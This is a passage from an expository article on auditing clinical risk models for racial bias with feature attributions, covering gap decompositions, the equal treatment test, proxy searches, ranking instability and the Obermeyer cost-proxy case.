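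Inputs can also affect the gap between two groups' average scores in opposite directions. For example, an invented score adds up past cost, chronic conditions and emergency visits with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In a linear model, an input's interventional attribution is its weight times the patient's value minus the average, so its contribution to the gap is its weight times the difference between the groups' averages for that input. The differences below are Black patients' average minus White patients', in standard deviations.

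| Input | Weight | Group difference | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cost | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.40 |
| Chronic conditions | 0.3 | +0.4 | +0.12 |
| Emergency visits | 0.2 | +0.3 | +0.06 |
| Total | | | −0.22 |

Black patients are sicker here but score lower, and the decomposition correctly attributes the lower score to cost. Cost lowers Black patients' relative score by 0.40, and the other two inputs raise it by 0.18. These amounts are clearer than percentages, because cost would account for 182% of the gap.

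The identity applies to whichever output the software explains, which for many models is the log-odds of the outcome, not its probability. Two groups can have the same average log-odds and very different average risks. If everyone in one group has log-odds of −2, their average risk is 12%. If half of the other group have log-odds of −4 and half have log-odds of 0, their average log-odds are also −2 but their average risk is 26%. An auditor who wants to explain a gap in risk, or in the share of patients offered a programme, has to calculate attributions for that quantity.

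### When the contributions cancel out

Now suppose the difference in past cost is only −0.36. Cost then contributes −0.18, the other inputs still contribute +0.12 and +0.06, and the prediction gap is zero. Black patients still lose points for low past spending and gain them for illness and emergency visits, but comparing the groups' average scores would not show this.

Mougan and colleagues designed a test for this situation. They define "equal treatment" of two groups as the whole set of a model's attributions being statistically independent of group membership. An auditor splits the data into three parts and trains the model on the first. The auditor then calculates attributions for the patients in the second part and trains another model, the inspector, to predict each patient's group from them. Finally, the auditor tests the inspector on the third part. An AUC clearly above 0.5 means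 that the model uses different inputs to score the two groups.

Equal treatment implies demographic parity, because the prediction is the sum of the attributions plus a constant. The reverse does not hold, as the example with no gap shows. If the inputs in that example are independent and normally distributed within each group, with a standard deviation of 1, the scores have the same distribution in both groups and predict group membership with an AUC of only 0.50. The best possible inspector would get an AUC of about 0.67 from the attributions.

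This kind of cancellation also occurs in real data. Mougan's thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, applies the test to models trained on US census records from California. For a model predicting whether someone's commute takes more than 20 minutes, a classifier given only the predictions could not distinguish Asian from Black commuters (AUC 0.502), but the inspector could (AUC 0.677). For a model predicting whether people had stayed at the same address, the AUC for distinguishing Asian people from people of mixed race was 0.511 using only the predictions and 0.753 for the inspector. When people in the income data were assigned to groups at random, the inspector's AUC was 0.501, so the test does not find differences everywhere.

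The inspector has to use all the attributions together. The thesis gives an example with two fair coins, where the score is the first coin minus the second and people belong to group 1 if their coins match. Everyone in group 1 scores 0, and everyone else scores −1 or 1. But in both groups, each coin's attribution is +0.5 half the time and −0.5 half the time. Comparing the groups one attribution at a time would miss the difference between them, and so would a logistic regression inspector, which can only add up the attributions with fixed weights. The choice of inspector also mattered on census data, where the AUC for the same boosted-tree model was 0.634 with a decision tree and 0.821 with logistic regression. An AUC near 0.5 may just mean that the inspector was too weak.

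The test is a good way to find out whether a model uses any input that differs between groups, but a high AUC is also a poor measure of how much that input matters. In a linear model, the attribution of any input with a nonzero weight is a rescaled copy of that input, so it contains exactly as much information about the patient's group. An ideal inspector would therefore get the same AUC whether the weight on cost were 0.5 or 0.005.

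The inspector's own coefficients, which the thesis uses to identify the sources of unequal treatment, have a related problem. In its linear example with independent inputs, the coefficient for input $i$ is approximately

$$\psi_i\approx\frac{\operatorname{cov}(X_i,Z)}{\beta_i\operatorname{var}(X_i)}$$

where $Z$ is the group and $\beta_i$ the health model's weight. Halving the weight doubles the coefficient, so an auditor who ranks inputs this way could put a nearly irrelevant one at the top. Rescaling the attributions to the same spread before training the inspector would avoid this, but it would also discard the information about how much each input matters.

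A health model can fail the equal treatment test for good reasons. A stroke model that uses blood pressure will fail whenever blood pressure differs between the groups, even if it predicts strokes equally well in both. The test shows that inputs contribute differently to the two groups' scores. An auditor has to judge whether those differences are legitimate, which is the same judgement they make when choosing which inputs count as proxies.

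### Inferring race and sex from attributions

The inspector can also be seen as a privacy attack. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations* (Duddu and Boutet, 2022) describes an attacker who knows the race and sex of some people, obtains a model's attributions for them, and trains a second model to infer race or sex from other people's attributions. Duddu and Boutet tested the attack on four datasets about income, reoffending, law school grades and credit, using four gradient-based attribution methods. Even when the original models received neither race nor sex, the attacks had average F1 scores of 0.83 for race and 0.77 for sex.

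F1 combines precision, the share of people the attack assigns to a group who really belong to it, with recall, the share of the group that it finds. The highest possible value is 1, so 0.83 sounds impressive. But an attacker who ignores the attributions and assigns everyone to the group has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the group's share $p$, which gives

$$F_1=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

That value is already 0.95 for a group that makes up 90% of the data. The shares in this table are estimated from the precision of attacks that found at least 97% of the group, because an attack that selects nearly everyone has a precision close to the group's share of the data.

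| Data | Attribute | Group's share | F1 from guessing | F1 of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | race | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Income | sex | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Reoffending | race | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.63–0.65 |
| Reoffending | sex | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.86–0.89 |
| Law school | race | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Law school | sex | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.54–0.70 |
| Credit | race | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.79–0.81 |
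| Credit | sex | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.72–0.74 |

Guessing would have averaged 0.84 for race and 0.79 for sex, slightly better than the attacks. The true shares could be a little lower than these estimates, which would make guessing less accurate, but the attacks' headline figures would still not be much better than guessing.

In at least two of the eight cases, the attributions did reveal some information about the attribute. For sex in the income data, 78% to 80% of the people whom the attacks assigned to the larger group belonged to it, compared with 66% of everyone. For race in the reoffending data, precision was 54% to 57%, compared with a share of about 48%. So Duddu and Boutet are right that a model's attributions can reveal an attribute the model never received, but their results don't show that this usually works well. Mougan and colleagues' AUCs are more informative, because guessing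 gives 0.5 whatever the sizes of the groups.

### Measuring how much an input adds to the bias

An auditor who has found a gap will usually want to know what would happen without a particular input. The decomposition can't answer that, because a model that loses an input and learns again will put more weight on others. Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, propose two scores that include this retraining. Let $h$ be any measure of bias, such as the size of the prediction gap. The occlusion score compares a model trained without input $j$ with the original, and the permutation score uses a model trained after shuffling that input's values among people:

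$$\rho_{\text{occl}}(j)=h(f_{-j})-h(f)\qquad \rho_{\text{perm}}(j)=h(f_{\pi(j)})-h(f)$$

A negative score means that removing the input reduced bias, so the input had been adding to it. If the model for the eight patients were retrained without insurance as an input, it would use only chronic conditions, which do not differ by race. The gap would fall from 10 points to zero, for a score of −10. Retraining without chronic conditions instead would leave the gap at 10 points, for a score of 0. In this example, the occlusion scores agree with the decomposition.

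Little and colleagues tested their scores on simulated data with ten inputs. Five of these influenced the outcome, and two of the five also differed between the groups. Both methods correctly gave those two inputs strongly negative scores. On census data from 45,222 people, with gender as the protected attribute and income above $50,000 as the outcome, the most negative score went to an input that records whether someone is a husband. That input is closely tied to sex, which may also explain why Duddu and Boutet could infer sex from attributions for the same kind of data. Hours worked per week also added to the bias, but removing it would reduce accuracy.

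Little and colleagues acknowledge that the permutation score can miss an input that is correlated with others. If two inputs carry the same information about sex, losing one of them can leave the model's behavior almost unchanged, so both can score near zero. Removing one input and retraining the full model has the same problem. For the census data, they instead trained 2,000 small models, each on a random fifth of the people and a random fifth of the inputs, and compared the models that lacked an input with the overall average. Most models that lack an input will also lack a given substitute for it, which should make it harder for one proxy to hide another. But these scores describe a collection of small models, while an auditor usually has to assess one large model that a hospital already uses.

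The scores also depend on how far the inputs offset each other. In the example with a gap of −0.22, removing cost while keeping the other weights the same changes the gap to +0.18. The gap shrinks by only 0.04, so cost gets an occlusion score of −0.04, even though it contributed −0.40 to the original gap. In the example with no gap, removing cost would create a gap of 0.18, so cost would get a positive score, as if it made the model fairer. The other two inputs would also get positive scores. No input can have a negative score when the bias is already zero, so these scores cannot detect the cancellation that the equal treatment test detects.

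### Contributions are not causes

None of these methods can show why an input differs between the groups. Suppose Black patients' poorer health alone would raise their past costs by 0.4 standard deviations, and worse access to care lowers them by 1.2. The net difference is the −0.8 in the first example. With a weight of 0.5, illness adds 0.20 to Black patients' relative score and poor access subtracts 0.60, but the decomposition gives only the total for cost, −0.40. It would give the same total if illness had no effect on cost and poor access lowered it by 0.8. A hospital deciding whether to change the model or improve access would want to know which is true.

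*On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), a survey, criticizes methods that divide a disparity among inputs for ignoring the causal relationships between them. It describes an alternative called FACTS, which divides the disparity among causal paths from the protected attribute to the outcome. In the example, race could affect the score through illness and cost, through access and cost, or through illness and the number of recorded conditions. This is closer to what the hospital needs, but somebody has to establish which variables directly affect which others, and the attributions contain no information about that.

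### Similar attributions as evidence of fairness

Different attributions between groups can reveal unequal treatment, but similar attributions don't necessarily show that a model is fair. In *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease*, Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025) concluded from similar attributions that their model was fair. The model looks for undiagnosed patients in the records of UCLA Health, a hospital system in Los Angeles. They developed it with data from 97,403 people in four groups: White, African American, Hispanic Latino and East Asian. Its inputs include diagnoses, age, use of health care, and race and ethnicity.

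Tran and colleagues took 100 patients without an Alzheimer's diagnosis from each group and calculated SHAP values for the model's 20 most important inputs. They then compared White patients with each of the other groups. The average absolute SHAP values did not differ significantly for most inputs, but exceptions included cancer screening and the length of the patient's record. The correlations between the inputs' values and their SHAP values did not differ significantly. Tran and colleagues concluded that the groups did not differ meaningfully, and that this reinforced the fairness of the model's predictions.

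The samples were too small to support that conclusion. With 100 patients per group and a correction for testing 20 inputs, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations. It would usually miss differences of 0.3 or 0.4, like those in conditions and emergency visits in the invented score. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) uses the term "no-power zone" for cases where a group is too small for an audit to reject the hypothesis of fairness. Tran and colleagues could have used larger samples, since a typical test set contained about 565 undiagnosed patients from even the smallest group. Using that many per group would have lowered the detectable difference to about 0.23 standard deviations.

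Including more patients does not help if the auditor compares the wrong statistics. If the two groups are the same size and cost has the same symmetric distribution around each group's average, the linear score with the gap of −0.22 gives cost an average attribution of −0.20 for Black patients and +0.20 for White patients. The average *absolute* attribution for cost is nevertheless identical in the two groups, because taking absolute values removes the sign. The average absolute attributions for the other two inputs also match. In a linear model, the correlation between an input and its attribution is also exactly 1 in both groups. A score that puts sicker patients below healthier ones would therefore pass both tests. Comparing the signed averages would have revealed the gap.

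Tran and colleagues also made some of the most important decisions about race in this study outside the part of the system that SHAP explains. During training, they gave extra positive labels to undiagnosed patients until each group's share of cases matched an estimate for the wider population, which ranged from 7.4% for East Asian to 18.6% for African American patients. They also chose a separate cut-off for each group, so two patients with the same predicted probability and the same SHAP values can get different results because of their race. Separate cut-offs may well be a good way to find patients whom doctors have missed, but attributions for the probability cannot show their effect.

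Tran and colleagues report a more convincing check of direct sensitivity to race. They changed each patient's recorded race, kept all other inputs and the cut-off the same, and counted how many cases the model still found. The share it found changed by at most 3%, compared with up to about 10% for simpler models. This is good evidence that the race input has little direct effect on which patients the model flags. The check does not test whether other inputs act as proxies for race, because those inputs did not change with it.

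Two groups can have identical attributions even when the model makes more errors in one of them, because attributions are calculated from the model and the patients' inputs, not their true outcomes. Suppose two groups of 100 patients have exactly the same inputs, so the model gives them the same scores and attributions and flags 10 people in each. In the first group, only those 10 are ill. In the second, another 10 are also ill, but doctors never recorded their symptoms. The model therefore misses half of the ill patients in the second group and none in the first. A model may also be equally accurate in two groups whose attributions are very different because one group is sicker.

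An auditor has to measure the error gap directly, which Tran and colleagues also did. Across 1,000 random test sets, the model found on average the same share of cases among African American patients as among White patients, and a share 3 percentage points lower among Hispanic Latino and East Asian patients. The intervals were wide, ranging from −12 to +12 points for African American patients. The results also depend on who counts as a case. Tran and colleagues used related diagnoses and dementia drugs to identify cases among patients without an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and for 44.6% of these cases the only evidence was a code for memory loss. If doctors record memory loss less often in one group, some of that group's missed cases will count as healthy, and the measured error gap will be too small.

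## Proxies spread over several correlated inputs

An auditor who reviews a model's inputs one at a time will notice a postcode, but can miss a proxy made of many inputs that each say little about race. Suppose a model uses 50 inputs such as missed appointments, distance to the nearest clinic and number of emergency visits. Each has a correlation of $r=0.3$ with race, and they are related to each other only through race. The squared correlation between race and the sum of $k$ of these inputs is

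$$\frac{k\,r^2}{1+(k-1)\,r^2}$$

This is 0.09 for one input, 0.50 for ten and 0.83 for all 50. No single input looks suspicious, but their sum comes close to recording the patient's race. Ceccon and colleagues mention the real case of browsing history, where the pages someone visits can together reveal their gender. The two coins in the previous section are an extreme case, since they reveal a person's group only when combined.

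Reviewing inputs one at a time is still common. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper from the lender Upstart, cites research in which institutions kept green, yellow and red lists of variables. Sharma's own test checks each input separately for any range of values in which one group is heavily over-represented. It catches inputs that reveal group membership for only a few people, which an ordinary correlation can miss. But inputs that pass can still reveal group membership in combination, and Sharma's proposed adjustment for inputs that fail depends on the remaining inputs being able to do this.

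### Searching a model for a proxy

Testing whether all the inputs together predict race does not solve the problem. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) point out that almost any protected attribute becomes predictable with enough inputs, so a ban on predictive inputs would rule out most machine-learned models. They look for proxies in the model's intermediate calculations. In their example, a bank knows which of four zip codes each applicant lives in, two mostly White and two mostly Black. If the bank lends only in the two White areas, its rule is a proxy for race. If it lends in one area of each kind, the zip code still predicts race, but the bank's rule does not.

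Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, turned this idea into a fast search for proxies made of many inputs. For a linear model $\hat Y=\beta_1X_1+\dots+\beta_nX_n$, they define a component as any sum that includes between none and all of each term:

$$P=\alpha_1\beta_1X_1+\dots+\alpha_n\beta_nX_n,\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le1$$

A component is a proxy for the attribute $A$ if two quantities both exceed thresholds that the auditor chooses:

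$$\text{association}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(P,A)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(P)\operatorname{Var}(A)}\qquad \text{influence}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(P)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y)}$$

Association is the squared correlation with the attribute. Influence measures how much the component varies compared with the model's output.

In the table of eight patients, the insurance term has an association of 0.33 with race and an influence of 0.43. The term for chronic conditions has no association with race. The whole model has an influence of 1 by definition, but its association with race is only 0.14 because the chronic conditions term adds variation unrelated to race. An auditor who looked only at the final score would underestimate how strongly the insurance term is associated with race.

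In a linear model, a component is also a weighted sum of the inputs' interventional SHAP values plus a constant. An auditor can therefore use these attributions to find a proxy spread over several inputs, but has to add them up before comparing them with race. Mougan and colleagues' inspector also combines attributions, but without an influence threshold it can flag an input that hardly affects the score.

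Because there are infinitely many components, Yeom and colleagues search them geometrically. They represent each variable as an arrow whose squared length is its variance. The association between two variables is the squared cosine of the angle between their arrows. Components whose association with the attribute passes the threshold lie inside a cone around the attribute's arrow or around its opposite, and the researchers search each cone for the longest component.

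Finding the longest component exactly can be difficult. Yeom and colleagues therefore also solve an easier problem, a second-order cone program, which replaces the length of a component with the sum of the lengths of its parts. That sum is never smaller than the true length. If it is below the influence threshold, the model has no proxy. If it is above the threshold, the auditor has to calculate the component's actual influence, which may still be below it. The searches took less than a second.

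Yeom and colleagues tried the method on a linear model that predicts violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 census and police variables. They had removed the variables that measure race directly, and they measured racial composition as the percentage of Black residents minus the percentage of White residents. The input most closely associated with race had an association of 0.73. With the association threshold set at 0.85, the search still found a proxy that combined 58 of the 90 inputs and had an influence of 0.34.

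The search maximises influence, so it adds terms unrelated to race until the association falls to the threshold. The 58 inputs may therefore not all have carried information about race. For the eight patients and a threshold of 0.2, the search would return the whole insurance term plus 71% of the conditions term, although conditions are unrelated to race. The important result is that a combination reached an association of 0.85 when no single input exceeded 0.73.

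Another proxy in the crime model had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, meaning its variance was 14.5 times that of the predictions. This can happen because other terms cancel most of it. Suppose two inputs are almost identical and have weights of 10 and −9. The first term has an influence of about 100, but the model behaves almost as if it had one input with a weight of 1. An influence far above 1 may reflect redundant inputs more than race. Redundancy also makes a proxy hard to remove. When Yeom and colleagues treated one input to the crime model as justified and searched again, the remaining inputs formed proxies that were nearly as strong.

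They found much weaker proxies in the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago's police used to score people's risk of involvement in a shooting. They had no access to the model, so they searched a linear copy that explained about 80% of the variation in its scores. At an association threshold of 0.03, the most influential proxy for race had an influence of 0.11, and at 0.07 the influence was zero. Accepting gang membership, one of the eight inputs, as justified removed much of the proxy use. The method can therefore show either that a model uses proxies or that it doesn't, although a linear copy may miss proxies in the remaining 20% of the variation.

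### Why correlated inputs change places

Correlated inputs also make it hard to say which of them a model relies on. If past cost and neighbourhood deprivation carry much of the same information, a model can use either and predict about equally well. A small change in the training data or the random seed can change how much the model uses each one.

*The Attribution Impossibility* turns this into a theorem about rankings of inputs by importance, such as the average absolute SHAP value. It considers three properties:

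- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts input $j$ above input $k$ whenever the model gives $j$ more importance.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair.

Suppose one training run produces a model that gives $j$ more importance than $k$, and another produces a model that does the opposite. A complete ranking must put one first, say $j$. A stable ranking must keep that order for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the second. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

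The proof checker Lean has verified this argument, and the core theorem assumes only that two such models exist. That assumption does most of the work. It holds when training involves randomness and the two inputs are interchangeable in the data, in which case each order appears half of the time. Real inputs are rarely interchangeable, so the useful question is how often retraining reverses their order. Let $\Delta$ be the average difference in importance between the two inputs, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference from one training run to the next. The probability that a retrained model reverses the average order is approximately

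$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 50% if the inputs are equally important on average, 31% if the gap is half a standard deviation and 2% if it is two.

High correlation alone doesn't make the order unstable. In a standard breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance changed places in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed places in only 2%. In a set of 32,581 loans from Lending Club, none of the correlated pairs was unstable. The theorem also applies to conditional attributions, which share credit among correlated inputs, if the inputs have equal effects and the same causal position.

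### Boosted trees and the first input chosen

Boosted trees, a common type of model for tabular health data, tend to exaggerate small differences between correlated inputs. They consist of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) explain in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that if the first tree splits on one of two similar inputs, it removes much of their shared information from the remaining errors. But what is left favours the input already in use, so later trees split on it slightly more often.

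*The Attribution Impossibility* estimates how large this advantage becomes. If the inputs have a correlation of $\rho$, the first one chosen keeps its full signal and the other contributes only the share of its variance that the first does not explain, $1-\rho^2$. If importance is proportional to how often the trees split on an input, the ratio of the two importances is

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

The formula gives 1.33 for a correlation of 0.5 and more than 10 for 0.95. The ratios in simulated data were usually much smaller at high correlations:

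| Correlation | Formula | Trees with one split | Trees of depth 3 | Trees of depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

The formula assumes that a single split captures all the information in the first input chosen. But a split divides patients into only two groups, which captures about 64% of the variance of a normally distributed input. Later trees can also use several inputs each. The formula therefore estimates the size of the imbalance poorly, though even a ratio of 1.3 is enough to put one input ahead of another in a ranking.

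Using a bigger model does not make importance rankings more reproducible. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 between inputs, Caraker and colleagues trained a single model with about 15,000 trees, and its rankings were less reproducible than those of any other method they tried. An input that was favored early in training could gain more importance over the inputs correlated with it as more trees were added.

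### How common the instability is

*The Attribution Impossibility* also reports a survey of 77 public datasets. For each one, the researchers trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds and looked at every pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. Six of the nine datasets they class as related to healthcare were unstable, although one of the nine is about software defects.

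These figures are for datasets, not pairs of inputs. A dataset with many inputs has more chances to contain an unstable pair, and the rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for the others. The researchers call 68% a conservative estimate because 20 models will often miss a pair that is only just unstable. But the estimate could also be too high, because a pair whose less common order has a true rate of 5% would still be counted as unstable about 7.5% of the time. If a dataset had 20 such pairs that behaved independently, at least one would be counted as unstable in 79% of surveys. The survey is good evidence that unstable rankings are common, but it can't show how often the instability affects an input that matters for fairness.

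### Averaging over retrained models

If the ranking of two inputs depends on the training run, one remedy is to train many models and average their attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends at least 25 models. Its method, DASH, varies the training settings to encourage different models to use different inputs, but changing the random seed is usually enough if the only goal is stability. Averaging attributions this way doesn't change the deployed model or its predictions.

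Two averages are almost never exactly equal, so the developer also needs a rule for declaring a tie. The proposed test divides the average difference between two inputs by its standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt M$ for $M$ models. If the result is below 1.96, the report lists the two inputs as tied. Leaving the pair unordered makes the averaged ranking stable and keeps it from contradicting the models about that pair, but the ranking is no longer complete.

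In one set of simulations, averaging 25 models reduced the rate of reversals from 16–19% to 3–4%. On the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues raised a stability score from 0.376 to 0.925, where 1 means that repeated runs give the same ranking. Simply retraining with different seeds reached about 0.86.

Twenty-five models are not always enough. To keep reversals to 5%, the number needed is about

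$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For the two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98, $\Delta/\sigma$ was about 0.15, so the formula gives 120 models. With 25 models, their order still changed 29.8% of the time. Reporting a tie is more sensible than training another 95 models to find out which of two nearly identical measurements ranks slightly higher.

If postcode, past cost and number of addresses all carry information about deprivation, their combined effect on the score matters more than how they rank individually. An auditor can add up their signed attributions for each patient and compare the totals between groups.

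### What the fairness-audit theorem says

*The Attribution Impossibility* applies its main theorem to audits for proxy discrimination. Suppose an auditor uses a single trained model to compare a proxy for a protected attribute with another input that raises no concern, and the two inputs are strongly correlated and similarly important on average. Under the theorem, the audit flags the proxy about half of the time, and two independent audits reach opposite conclusions half of the time.

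In this theorem, an audit "flags the proxy" if it ranks the proxy above the other input. The result does not cover audits that measure the prediction gap or add the two attributions together. The probability is close to one half only if the inputs are almost equally important. With a gap in importance of one standard deviation, a retrained model would reverse the order 16% of the time, and two independent audits would disagree 27% of the time.

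The two audits in the theorem examine two models trained separately with the same procedure, not one deployed model. A hospital's current model has fixed weights or trees, so its exact SHAP values are the same every time if the auditor uses the same patients and background data. According to the paper, its result concerns the set of models that training could have produced, and a fixed procedure with a fixed seed gives a reproducible ranking.

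Approximating SHAP values also adds some randomness. In one test, the researchers kept a neural network fixed and recalculated its attributions 20 times with different samples of 50 background patients. The order was unstable for 11% of the pairs of inputs. This fell to 4% with 200 background patients. Across 20 separately trained networks, the order was unstable for 87% of pairs. An auditor can reduce the approximation error with more computation, without retraining any model.

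For an auditor who holds one model, that model's own attributions are the relevant ones, and averaging over 25 others could mislead. If one model scores patients only by neighbourhood deprivation and another only by past cost, and the two standardised inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the scores typically differ by about 0.45 standard deviations. A patient with low costs in a deprived area can get quite different scores from the two models, so it matters which one the hospital uses. Averaging their attributions would make both inputs look equally important, which is true of neither model. An auditor who holds the deprivation model can say that it relies more on deprivation than on cost, but not that the vendor's next version will.

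An input's importance ranking can change from one training run to the next because cost or another correlated input takes over its role. If postcode falls from third in March to eighth in April, a developer who retrains every month might conclude that the model has stopped using it as a proxy, when the change could come entirely from the training run. To check, the developer can train several models on each month's data and see whether the rankings differ more between months than within them. In a simulation that added 5% noise to the data at each of 50 retraining rounds, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.65 after ten rounds and to 0.18 after 31.

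Patients can also get different explanations from different versions of a model. In a simulated lending system with five correlated income inputs, 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models produced the explanation. A hospital that tells patients why they did not qualify for a programme could have the same problem. Averaging explanations across models would make them more consistent, but they would no longer describe the model that made the decision.

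### Explanations that apply to only one group

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, use logic instead of rankings. They explain a decision with a set of facts about the person that guarantees it, whatever the person's other characteristics. To find such a set, a program starts with every fact the model is given about the person and removes each in turn, putting it back if some combination of values for the missing facts would change the decision. The remaining facts form an abductive explanation, and none can be removed without losing the guarantee.

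An explanation is a factor of proxy discrimination if it does not include the protected attribute but everyone it applies to in the real world has the same value of that attribute. A decision can have several explanations, and it counts as biased only if every explanation either includes the protected attribute or applies to just one group.

The table of eight patients shows why that last requirement matters. Patient 8 has no private insurance, which guarantees a refusal because even four conditions give only 40 of the 50 points needed for an offer. This is the only explanation for patient 8's refusal, and both patients without private insurance are Black, so the refusal is biased. Patient 6 has no private insurance either, but having only two conditions would also guarantee a refusal. That second explanation applies to Black and White patients alike, so patient 6's refusal does not count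 as biased.

Sonna and Grastien's own example uses a simplified set of German credit records in which every input is a yes-or-no variable. A man called Yahya gets a good credit rating. The explanation consists of his age group, his savings, the duration of his last credit, the purpose of his loan (a car) and his being single. The records contain no single women borrowing for a car, so the explanation applies only to men. Sonna and Grastien therefore class the decision as biased, although the explanation does not mention gender. The proxy is again a combination of inputs, since they derive his gender from his marital status and the purpose of his loan together.

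They nevertheless judge that the decision treats Yahya fairly. A woman who is not single and has the same age group, savings and credit duration would also get a good rating, and they treat her explanation as the counterpart of his. They conclude that a fair decision may sometimes need to use a proxy, because the same ability to repay can appear differently in men's and women's records. But that conclusion depends on who counts as Yahya's counterpart, which someone has to decide before applying the logic.

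The definition is also sensitive to exceptions, because everyone an explanation applies to must share the attribute. If one White patient in the table had no private insurance, the explanation for patient 8 would apply to both races and would no longer count as proxy discrimination. The association that Yeom and colleagues measure would fall but not disappear. Sonna and Grastien's appendix includes such an exception. It explains the good rating of Hawa, a single woman borrowing for a car. If she were a real applicant, Yahya's explanation would not apply only to men.

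The opposite error is likely when an explanation applies to very few people. If half of a hospital's patients are Black and half are White, and an explanation fits three unrelated patients, there is a one in four chance that all three are the same race. Medical records contain thousands of possible codes, so many combinations occur in only a few patients. Sonna and Grastien present their method as a proof of concept and have yet to test it on larger datasets. To work on health records, the method would need a minimum number of patients per explanation and some tolerance for exceptions.

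## Risk models built from medical records and insurance claims

A widely discussed case of racial bias in health care involves a care-management model that predicts next year's medical costs. Its developers left race out, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but it gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found this by comparing the scores with measures of illness, a comparison that attributions alone could not have replaced. Other models built from health records have biases that attributions miss for different reasons.

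### Same score, different illness

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the model's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They also had the insurance claims used to calculate the scores, and diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs from the hospital's records. They could therefore compare each score with the patient's costs in the following year and with how ill the patient was, both of which the model was supposed to capture.

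Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who checked the scores only against costs, the outcome the model predicts, would have found almost nothing wrong.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, where the health system automatically flags patients for extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia. Costs did not reflect these differences because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number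 of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer inpatient operations and specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection to estimate how many places in the programme the disparity affected. They took the White patient just above the threshold and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients nearest the threshold were equally ill. Black patients' share of the automatically flagged group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps use illnesses that a model would have to predict, so 46.5% is a measure of the disparity and not a forecast of what a better model would achieve.

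Direct sensitivity to race was zero because race was not an input. Proxy sensitivity was present because less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, and the claims data carried that difference into the scores. The prediction gap went in the opposite direction, with the average Black patient at the 52nd percentile and the average White patient at the 50th. This was because Black patients were sicker overall, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2, which slightly outweighed the lower spending. An auditor looking for lower average scores among Black patients could have concluded that the model favoured them. The error gap was close to zero when scores were compared with costs, but large when they were compared with illness.

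### Why accurate attributions miss the wrong target

The article by Obermeyer and colleagues does not mention SHAP or any other attribution method, but an invented example shows what SHAP would have added. A model predicts a cost of $1,000, plus $1,500 for each chronic condition and $450 for each specialist visit in the past year. It predicts $5,800 for the average patient, who has two conditions and four visits. Two patients, one White and one Black, both have four conditions, but the White patient saw a specialist six times and the Black patient twice.

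| | White patient | Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | $5,800 | $5,800 |
| Contribution of chronic conditions | +$3,000 | +$3,000 |
| Contribution of specialist visits | +$900 | −$900 |
| Predicted cost | $9,700 | $7,900 |

Suppose both predictions turn out to be exactly right. The attributions are right too, because having only two visits lowered the Black patient's predicted cost by $900. But the patient may have made fewer visits because the illness was mild, or because specialists were hard to reach. The lower score is reasonable in the first case, but in the second it means a patient who needs help doesn't get it. The attribution is −$900 in both cases because the SHAP formula uses only the model and its inputs, which don't include the patient's actual need.

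The real model uses past cost as an input and future cost as the label. Only the input gets an attribution, even though the label affects every weight in the model. A large attribution for past cost would not show that the label is wrong. Sicker people cost more on average, so a model trained to predict illness might also rely on past cost.

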